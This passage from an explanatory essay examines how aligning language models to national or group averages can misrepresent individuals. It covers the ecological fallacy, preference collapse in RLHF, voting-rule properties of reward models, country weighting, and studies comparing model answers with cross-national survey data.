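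Sorensen and colleagues therefore suggest that when developers steer a model by group, they may need to test attributes in combination. But combinations multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so a national sample of 1,200 people would average about one person per group.

### The ecological fallacy

No one could work out the four figures inside that table from its totals alone. This is why group figures are a poor guide to individuals, and it explains the best-known demonstration of the ecological fallacy. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used 1930 United States census figures to study who could not read. He calculated each correlation three times, using regions, then states, then individuals as the units. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

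| Illiteracy and | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

Race was much less closely tied to literacy among individuals than the regional figures suggested. About 84 per cent of Black people aged ten and over were literate, compared with 97 per cent of white people. For immigrants, the pattern across states was the reverse of the pattern among individuals. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, but immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the country (10 per cent against 3 per cent). A likely reason is that many immigrants settled in states where other people had had better schooling.

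In Robinson's figures for the Pacific region, about 77,000 people were Black, and 73,000 people of all races were illiterate. From those totals alone, the number of illiterate Black people could have been anything from none to 73,000. It was about 2,000. Robinson also explained why correlations tend to rise when researchers merge small areas into larger ones, as happened when states were merged into regions. The same can happen when researchers compare whole countries.

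The same reversal can happen with values. In one invented country, 80 per cent of people are religious and 60 per cent think parents should choose their daughters' husbands. In another, 20 per cent are religious and 30 per cent favour parental choice. Support is higher in the more religious country, but religious people could still be less likely than non-religious people to favour parental choice in both countries. The national totals would be the same if 55 per cent of religious people and 80 per cent of non-religious people were in favour in the first country, and 10 per cent and 35 per cent in the second. A chatbot relying on those totals might take the woman's religion as a sign that she favours parental choice.

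Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, argue that people use "ecological fallacy" for several different mistakes. One is assuming that each member of a group has the group's average trait. Another, which Robinson's example illustrates, is assuming that two traits that are correlated across groups are also correlated across individuals. Brewer and Venaik think researchers who use Hofstede's national culture scores often make a further mistake about what the scores measure.

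Hofstede built his score for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, from three questions whose average answers were correlated across 53 countries. In countries where more employees described their manager as autocratic or persuasive, fewer said that employees were unafraid to disagree, with a correlation of −0.44. Among individuals that correlation was −0.05, and the three answers hardly formed a pattern. The score therefore doesn't describe a trait that individuals have, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular Malaysian has "high power distance" in Hofstede's sense. Minkov and Hofstede agreed in 2011 that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". This objection is weaker for the cultural map as AI researchers usually calculate it, because they derive its two scales from individual respondents' answers.

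Group figures can still be useful. According to Harvard Medical School, a team at Harvard's school of public health later reanalyzed Robinson's data and accepted his calculations, but thought that others had read too much into them. Some causes are features of a place, and a researcher who looked only at individuals might miss them. For example, a state's low spending on schools for Black children would help explain why so many there could not read. Similarly, a country's marriage laws affect the woman's situation whatever she thinks of them.

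### Describing a culture by the spread of its answers

Witte and colleagues propose replacing the average with a count of how many people hold each set of priorities. They used 92,415 sets of answers from 30 countries in two rounds of the European Social Survey. Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The method works like this:

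1. Take a person's rating of each value and subtract her average rating, which leaves her relative priorities.
2. Write out ten ideal rankings, one for each value. Someone who puts conformity first, for example, should put tradition second and place stimulation and hedonism last.
3. Assign the person to the ranking that best matches her priorities. If no correlation reaches 0.5, leave her unclassified.
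4. Work out what share of each country's people belongs to each type.

The table gives results from the 2014 round. Benevolence here means care for the people close to you, universalism means concern for all people and for nature, and self-direction means thinking and choosing for yourself.

| Type | Poland | Czechia | Sweden | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 19.9% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
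| Tradition | 11.7% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Benevolence | 26.5% | 14.9% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| Universalism | 7.8% | 6.4% | 31.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-direction | 2.8% | 3.6% | 18.2% | 5.6% |
| The five other types | 5.5% | 21.3% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| Unclassified | 25.8% | 36.2% | 18.7% | 48.2% |

These shares are much more informative than an average. A Pole is about seven times as likely as a Swede to be a conformity type, but four Poles in five are not. None of the ten types included even a third of the people in any of the 30 countries.

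About 30 per cent of all respondents fitted no type, even though a correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, at which the ideal ranking accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a person's ratings. Witte and colleagues describe these people's priorities as diffuse and unsystematic. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Others may have thought-out values that don't fit Schwartz's circle. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about marriage may care deeply about both her family's traditions and her own independence.

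To compare countries, Witte and colleagues then rank the types within each one and reduce the rankings to two scores per country, which loses some of the detail they had gained. Conformity ranks third in both Poland and Czechia, counting the unclassified as a type, so the difference between 19.9 and 10.8 per cent disappears. A developer who wanted the spread of opinion would do better to use the table than the scores.

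Even the full spread of answers doesn't show who holds which view. In one country, all the men might think that parents should choose their daughters' husbands, and all the women might think that they shouldn't. In another, half the men and half the women might hold each view. Both countries would be split 50–50, but only in the first would all the women whose husbands are chosen for them oppose the practice.

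When researchers count only whether people agree, the spread also leaves out how strongly they feel. Someone who mildly prefers parental choice counts as much as someone who would leave home to avoid it. The spread leaves out people's reasons too. The young people in the city and the old people in the village both wanted couples to live with the husband's parents, but cheaper flats would probably change only the young people's answers.

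Sorensen and colleagues note that a model which reproduces a population's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them will often give harmful opinions if they are common, unless developers also limit which answers are acceptable. For many open-ended questions, there may also be no survey to match.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

Preference training usually starts from less information than a survey collects. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a rater's choice between two answers doesn't record why she preferred one or how strongly. It also doesn't record whether she was choosing for herself or for the public good.

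Say that 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A, which tells the woman to decide for herself, and 30 per cent prefer answer B, which tells her to follow her parents' wishes. Developers usually train the reward model with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, and predicts how often people will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds of preferring A are this probability divided by the probability of preferring B, which equals e^(r(A) − r(B)). The raters' odds are 70 to 30, or 7/3, so the reward model fits their choices when A's lead, r(A) − r(B), is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. No information has been lost yet, because anyone who knows the lead can recover the 70 per cent.

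Next, developers adjust the language model to earn as much reward as possible. With no other instruction, the best policy is to give answer A every time. This would be so even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. To restrain the model, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

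odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the odds before training were 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is ln(7/3)/0.1, or about 8.47, and e^8.47 is about 4,780, which is the same as (7/3)^10. At the optimum, the model gives answer A about 4,780 times for every B, or 99.98 per cent of the time.

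The next table repeats the calculation for other majorities and penalty weights, always from an even start.

| Raters who prefer A | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

A penalty weight of 1 would preserve the raters' split exactly only if the starting model gave each answer equally often, and Xiao and colleagues say that no real starting model does. If the starting model already gave A 90 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that to 95 per cent. If it gave A only 10 per cent of the time, training would raise that to just 21 per cent, so the model would still mostly give the answer that most raters rejected, because the patterns in its earlier training text would outweigh the raters' choices.

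Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the optimum matches the raters' split. This brought two small models closer to the split, but neither matched it. Developers can also reduce the effect by stopping training before the model reaches the optimum, though training still pushes the model towards the same result.

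A developer should sometimes want a model's answers to be nearly unanimous. If 70 per cent of raters recognise the right answer to a sum, a good model gives that answer every time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard method treats all conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. That is reasonable for the sum but probably not for the woman's question. She might be content with a chatbot that consistently favours her choice, but she would learn nothing from it about the 30 per cent who disagreed.

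### Preference training as an election

With two answers, the reward model favours the one that more raters prefer, but with three or more, the ranking depends on how the model combines their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

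When the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer that wins more often on average must have the higher reward.

Add a third answer to the woman's question, so that the raters compare these:

- A: decide for yourself.
- B: talk to your parents, then decide.
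- C: follow your parents' wishes.

Of 100 raters, 51 rank three options in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but B beats C by 100 to 0.

| Answer | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

The reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. It isn't obviously a failing here, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad support over divisive ones, and that critics complain this rewards blandness.

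A more serious objection is that B wins only because C is included. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. The rankings could be the same even if C were only a clumsier wording of B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winner may depend on which paraphrases a model happened to generate. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 who favour A falsely ranked B last, the counts would be 51 per cent for A, 50 for C and 49 for B, and A would win.

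Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then come first, but a 51 to 49 contest would count the same as a unanimous one, as in the vote among three countries.

None of these rules considers how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for American students who are applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 such students each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, and 20 poorer students each gain 10. Mentioning the grant would do 120 points more good than harm, but the students would vote against it 80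 to 20.

Collecting more votes wouldn't help. If the 20 students gained only 1 point each, mentioning the grant would do more harm than good, but the vote would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one cannot in general tell from comparisons which answer has the higher average benefit. They also warn that a system that follows whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see which answers divide people.

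In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss can be. They describe the standard reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They assume that people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, so the choices contain some information about how strongly people feel. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee the highest possible average satisfaction. Suppose that someone who sees the largest possible difference between two answers picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. In the worst case, even the best method then achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible average satisfaction, and standard preference training can do far worse. A typical population might lose much less.

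### One answer for two countries

Dividing people into groups can reduce these losses as well as cause them. For example, two countries might have equal populations. In the first, 90 per cent of people prefer answer A and 10 per cent prefer B. In the second, 30 per cent prefer A and 70 per cent prefer B.

| Policy | Poorly served in the first country | Poorly served in the second country | Overall |
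|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| B for everyone | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A in the first country, B in the second | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Overall, 60 per cent of people prefer A, so a single model trained on everyone's choices would favour A and fail the other 40 per cent. Giving each country its majority's answer would fail only 20 per cent. This is the best argument for using cultural groups, and it requires only that the majorities differ, not that either country is uniform. If the second country favoured A by 60 to 40, both countries would get A, and sorting people by country would help nobody.

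The improvement also leaves the 30 per cent in the second country who prefer A worse off, because the shared answer suited them. If the woman is one of them, the chatbot stopped giving her advice that suited her when developers made it more sensitive to her culture. Grouping people differently might leave fewer of them with unsuitable advice.

Some questions should have one answer everywhere. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) mentions cases where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy doesn't depend on what most people in a country believe, and a chatbot that changed its answer to match each country's beliefs would harm people.

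Developers can also choose several answers instead of a single winner. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) draws on elections that fill several seats, where a good result represents the minority as well as the majority. A chatbot that offered the woman a ranked list of suggestions could give some of the places to views that most people reject. The paper finds that a proportional ranking is not always possible, but that one kind of proportionality can be guaranteed if preferences have enough structure, such as when they are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Advice that ranges from "obey your parents" to "ignore them" might fit, but many moral questions won't.

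### Weighting by country or by head

The two countries above had equal populations. Real countries differ enormously in size, so anyone who combines their answers faces the difficult question of how much each country should count.

On the survey item about making one's parents proud, 84 per cent of Egyptians and 14 per cent of Czechs strongly agreed. The two samples were the same size, although Egypt has roughly ten times as many people. Merging the samples therefore counts the two countries equally and gives 49 per cent strong agreement, whereas counting each person equally gives about 78 per cent. Someone who merged them might not notice that each Czech had counted about ten times as much as each Egyptian.

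For some purposes it makes sense to count each country once. A researcher who wants to know whether richer countries have different values has one observation per country, however many people live there. Witte and colleagues gave each country equal weight when they compared value types, so Iceland counted as much as Russia. But the choice of what a chatbot should tell people affects them, so deciding how much weight each country gets becomes a moral choice.

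When each person counts equally, no one's opinion counts for less because they live in a populous country. But people in small countries would have almost no influence on a shared answer. Even if they all agreed about something that mattered a great deal to them, a few large countries could outvote them every time. Counting by country prevents this by giving each country one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly.

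That protection goes to countries, though, not to minorities in general. Twenty million people who share a minority view in a large country get no extra weight, while five million people with their own country do. Dissenters in the small country may even be worse off, because the extra weight mostly goes to the majority they disagree with. Counting by country also makes the result depend on where borders are. When Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993, this rule would have doubled its people's combined influence even if their views had stayed the same.

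A compromise is to give larger countries more weight, but less than in proportion to their populations. Someone then has to decide how much a group should count apart from its members, which can't be settled with survey data. Developers can't avoid the issue by leaving the data as they are. If a company hires 900 raters in one country and 100 in another, it has given the first country nine times the weight, perhaps only because raters were easier to find there.

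Developers can at least calculate the result both ways and publish both. Sometimes the two results barely differ. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy across nine regions was 0.946 when he weighted the regions by population and 0.944 when he counted each region once. But for the question about making parents proud, the share of people in the two countries who strongly agree is either just under half or more than three-quarters, depending on the method.

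## What studies of AI systems have found

Hypothetical examples show what combining values by group can lose. Researchers need experiments to find out whether real language models lose the same things, and the first experiments mostly compared models with whole countries.

### Comparing a model with a country

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave a language model multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues plotted OpenAI's models on the cultural map and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

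Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards opinion there, though some of the new answers seemed to reflect stereotypes. Tao and colleagues reported in 2024 that such prompting brought OpenAI's newer models closer to the country's position on the map in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

These methods couldn't show which people in a country a model resembled. If country prompting brings a chatbot's advice closer to average opinion in the country of the woman who asked about marriage, the alignment score will improve even if the advice is now closer to her parents' views and further from hers. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion" (quoted in Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026, *Carefully Considering Culture*).

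A model's answers to survey questions can also depend on trivial details. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes 2022 tests in which Google's LaMDA model gave quite different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found that changing the order of the options made models' answers inconsistent, and that the answers came closer to human survey results when models could answer freely. A small shift in a model's position on the map may therefore come from the wording of the test.

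### Country against fifteen social traits

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individuals instead. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They then kept the questions that every model had answered. For one person, one model and one question, the alignment score is:

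score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging over all the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model. The table shows how far apart some groups' average scores were across the ten models.

| Groups compared | Gap in average alignment score |
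|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The models tended to agree more with people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. The gap in agreement between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than the gap for any social trait, but those two countries were the extremes among 30.

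It is fairer to compare how well each kind of information predicts a person's score. Wightman and colleagues predicted scores from country alone, from 15 social traits such as age, education, occupation and religion, and from both together, and tested the predictions on people whose scores they had held back. Country alone explained between 7.3 per cent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in scores. For every model, it did about as well as the 15 traits together, or better. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7).

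Models might agree more with respondents from some countries than others only because the countries' populations have different social mixes. For example, if models agree more with graduates, a country with few graduates will have a low average. To test this, the researchers gave extra weight to respondents whose traits were common in the whole sample but rare in their own country, so that every country had roughly the same social mix. If the mix explained the gaps, the national averages should have moved closer together, but their standard deviation shrank by only 1 to 15 per cent, depending on the model. The adjustment worked less well for religious denomination than for other traits, so religion may still account for part of the apparent effect of country.

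Wightman and colleagues looked for patterns like the one in the invented country where age and place predicted answers only when combined. They compared a simple method that adds up the effect of each trait with one that can detect combinations. For nine of the ten models, the second method predicted scores only slightly better. A trait that goes with lower agreement in one country therefore seems to go with lower agreement in most of the others.

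How much country mattered depended on the questions. The full set covers topics such as adoption by gay couples, climate change and European unification. When the researchers used only the survey's 21 questions on Schwartz's abstract values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less relative to the social traits. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained much more than the social traits. The researchers suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. Saucier and colleagues had also found that countries differ more on concrete matters such as family roles than on general values.

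Defenders of national comparisons, such as Akaliyski and colleagues, can cite these results, because where someone lives was as predictive as fifteen other facts about them, and the social make-up of countries doesn't explain this away. Critics can reply that all 16 facts together still left at least 57 per cent of the variation unexplained. Random error accounts for some of that, but probably less than in studies of single answers, because each score is an average over more than 40 questions. Wightman and colleagues conclude that researchers need both country and social traits.

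The percentages describe agreement with a model rather than values. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 both score 0.6, although they disagree with each other as much as the scale allows. The same respondents' answers gave a country share of 7.3 per cent with one model and 27.8 per cent with another, so neither figure can be the share of variation in Europeans' values that lies between countries. Some models, including Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which raises their agreement with anyone who avoids extreme answers, whatever that person believes. The researchers checked for this and found that it didn't explain their main results.

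### Varied people and similar models

Each of those models had a single set of answers to compare with those of 50,000 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) tested whether the answers of different models vary as much as people's preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

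The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four possible replies to each. Two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. In one of the researchers' examples, a user struggling with a loss might prefer comfort that affirms her faith or comfort that doesn't mention religion. About 70 per cent of the requests used the two scales of the cultural map. A participant scored 1 for each secular-rational or self-expression reply she chose, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one.

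The two scales divide people into four quadrants, and each of the five countries had a substantial share of people in every quadrant. The populations therefore overlapped heavily on the scales researchers use to tell nations apart, though their averages may still have differed. Scores across the whole sample clustered around "balanced".

Some of this variety is probably chance. Someone who saw 20 requests would have seen about 14 on the two scales, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. A person who picked among the three prepared replies at random would average about 0.5 on each scale, give or take about 0.15, and a country of such people would be spread evenly over the four quadrants. People also choose replies for their tone or length. The spread shows that people in a country want different replies, but it probably overstates how much their values differ.

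The uniformity of the models is harder to dispute. Zhang and colleagues collected free-form replies to the same requests from 21 models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to place them on the scales. In English, almost every score was in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest model scores on each scale, and this was a generous test because it counted everyone in that corner as a match. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

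Uniform replies also affect preference training, because raters can only choose among the replies they see. When a model wrote four replies to the same request in the usual way, at least one leaned traditional only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one leaned towards survival values 30 per cent of the time. If all four replies tell the woman to decide for herself, a rater who thinks she should listen to her parents can't record that view, so it is lost before anyone adds up the votes. The models can write the missing replies, since those figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent when the researchers asked for four replies that represented diverse values.

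### Whose ratings change a model

Raters also disagree about the replies they do see, so developers must decide whose ratings to use and how to handle the disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both decisions in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

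In a study by Ali and colleagues, people who rated the same reply on the same quality gave different ratings in 85 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different. Some differences were between social groups. Men rated the replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black raters gave 44 per cent higher ratings for emotional awareness than white raters, and conservatives gave ratings more than a quarter higher than liberals. Ali and colleagues also included country in the analysis, but they highlight the effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

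The researchers then trained seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic replies than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the toxicity score. Models were more emotionally aware when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives' (by 0.049), and on white raters' than on Black raters' (by 0.046). Conservatives and Black raters had rated the original replies more highly, which likely gave the training less to correct.

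Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. On a standard measure of agreement about toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. If a developer built a separate model for each group, the one trained on women's ratings, for example, would still learn from women who often disagree.

For the second decision, Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and handled disagreement in five ways.

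| What the researchers did with several ratings of one reply | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept them all | 0.242 |
| Averaged them | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Kept only the first rater's | 0.146 |
| Used only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than a majority vote did. The difference between the two methods, 0.084, was more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so it seems less harmful here than a majority vote, perhaps because a strong objection from one rater in three still lowers the average. Using only unanimous ratings did poorly, which may be partly because raters rarely all agreed, leaving little data.

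The study is weaker evidence that keeping disagreement among raters serves the people who disagree. Ali and colleagues measured success by how toxic GPT-4o-mini judged the new replies to be, and its judgements matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. A model could become much less toxic by this single standard without moving any closer to the views of raters in the minority.

### How models exaggerate a consensus

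Critics accuse language models of flattening groups, which means making their members sound more alike than they are. Showing this requires a measure of how much the members agree in the first place. Pothugunta and Lalor took one from anthropology, where Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986. The method looks for a shared outlook in people's answers without assuming in advance what it is:

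1. Calculate how similar each pair of people's answers are across all the questions, as a correlation.
2. Find the main patterns in this table of correlations. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number for how much of the agreement it accounts for.
3. Compare the two largest eigenvalues. If the first is much larger than the second, one shared outlook accounts for most of the agreement. If they are close, there is no single consensus, and there may be several outlooks.
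4. Score each person by how strongly her answers follow the first pattern. The theory calls this "cultural competence".
5. Average everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores. The result is the group's consensus answer to each question.

"Competence" is a misleading name, because the woman who asked about marriage would get a low score if she rejected her country's customs, even if she knew them perfectly.

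The eigenvalues always add up to the number of people, so in a hypothetical group of four, the first eigenvalue divided by four is the share of agreement that the main pattern explains.

| How the four people's answers are related | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 77.5% |
| Two couples, with 0.7 within each couple and 0 between them | 1.7 | 1.7 | 42.5% |
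| Two couples, with 0.7 within each couple and −0.7 between them | 3.1 | 0.3 | 77.5% |

The method separates the first group from the second, but its eigenvalues don't reveal the split in the third group, where two couples hold opposite views. They are the same as if all four people agreed. The signs of the scores would reveal the split, because one couple's scores would be positive and the other's negative, but Pothugunta and Lalor drop the sign when they calculate competence. Their formula would count all four people as equally competent and put the "consensus" halfway between the two couples' views, a position both couples reject.

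They applied the method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 topics. They then asked ten models, most of them open ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen, how someone from each country would answer. They used six different prompts with each model, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They checked how often the models' consensus answer matched the people's, and whether the main pattern explained more of the agreement among the models than among the people. The first figure in each cell is for five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), and the second is for five less diverse ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

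| Topic | Consensus answers that matched | Extra agreement among models, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +22.8, +12.1 |
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +16.7, +17.6 |
| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 61%, 63% | +4.2, +6.5 |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +20.2, +15.0 |
| Economic values | 28%, 32% | +13.9, +8.2 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −3.1, −30.5 |

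On corruption and religion, the models mostly identified the right consensus but exaggerated its strength. On science and the economy, they gave similar answers to one another, but those answers usually differed from the people's consensus. On well-being, they missed a consensus that people had, especially in the less diverse countries. The well-being questions were about going without food, medicine or a safe home, so this failure concerns how models represent living conditions more than how they represent people's values.

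On some topics, certain models also got higher competence scores than the average person. A higher score means the model was more typical of the country than its people usually are, much as a stereotype is. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading it as superior knowledge of the culture.

These results may overstate the flattening. The 60 sets of answers came from only ten models, and six sets from the same model will tend to be alike. Most of the prompts also asked how "someone" from the country would answer. If 70 per cent of Peruvians agree with a statement, "agree" is the best reply to that question every time, so giving it doesn't necessarily show that a model treats all Peruvians as alike. A stricter test would have models answer as 60 different Peruvians and compare the spread of those answers with the survey's.

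Pothugunta and Lalor call the two sets of countries "multi-culture" and "single-culture", but they divided them using an index of ethnic diversity, the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. The index is 0.01 for Japan and 0.66 for Peru. These labels assume that a country with one main ethnic group has a uniform culture, an assumption the method could have tested. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant difference between the two sets of countries on only one of the 12 topics, well-being.

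### Training on individuals and testing against averages

If a country's name prompts a stereotype, developers could give the model more information about individuals, such as their age, sex and occupation. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) call such traits only indirect proxies for values, and build their imaginary respondents from survey answers instead. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did something similar for preference training in *PLURAL*. Their data set, also called PLURAL, is based on a joint release of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. The first version uses 100 people from each of 20 countries, whom the researchers chose to match the national mix of sex, age and education.

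Language models turned each respondent's answers to related survey questions into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that doesn't. For example, if a respondent rated family far above leisure, the request might come from a person torn between a holiday and a relative's wedding. The data set has about 500,000 of these comparisons. Each is based on one respondent's answers, so the data set keeps the views of people who disagree with their compatriots instead of averaging them out.

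Agarwal and colleagues checked that the conversion preserved this variety by measuring how much respondents from the same country differed from one another before and after. The two distributions differed by only about 5 per cent of the average distance between two people. This shows that the conversion preserved the amount of variety, but is weaker evidence that it preserved each person's views, because the distances could have stayed the same even if the language models had replaced one unusual opinion with another.

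The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas and compared the average scores with national profiles from GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Country prompting reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Tao and colleagues found more encouraging results for country prompting, but they tested larger models and used ten survey questions instead of open dilemmas.

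The trained models were still much too similar to one another, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Models trained instead to imitate preferred replies, without comparing them with rejected ones, kept 30 per cent. Some of the variation is therefore lost during training, even when the data are varied.

These tests do not measure variety within a country. A model that always gave the national average would have had no error, even though it ignored every dissenter kept in the data set. The researchers also showed pairs of replies to people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which was "more typical of values commonly held" there. The judges chose the PLURAL-trained model's reply over the original model's 66 per cent of the time, but a stereotyped reply might also do well on that question. Agarwal and colleagues describe the line between representation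 and stereotyping as ambiguous, and treat country averages as only one possible target for training.

### National data as an approximation

PLURAL also contains some of the best evidence for using national data, because it shows that people's answers differ by nationality. Agarwal and colleagues used only respondents' survey answers to predict which of the five countries each person came from. They were right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

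People within each country could still disagree widely. Many answers together can identify a person's group, as in the invented test of a hundred beliefs, but a chatbot usually has to guess the woman's view on one question from her known or assumed country. The five countries also differed greatly from one another, and telling Czechs from Slovaks would presumably be harder.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, reject using nationality, race or religion as a stand-in for culture. They argue that this reduces culture to static categories, and that a reply can fit a culture only in the context of a particular conversation. The paper reports no experiments. Their argument is persuasive against treating a country score as the definition of a culture. But a developer who uses the score as a rough prediction only needs it to be more accurate than guessing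 without it, and the European results suggest that knowing the country helps.

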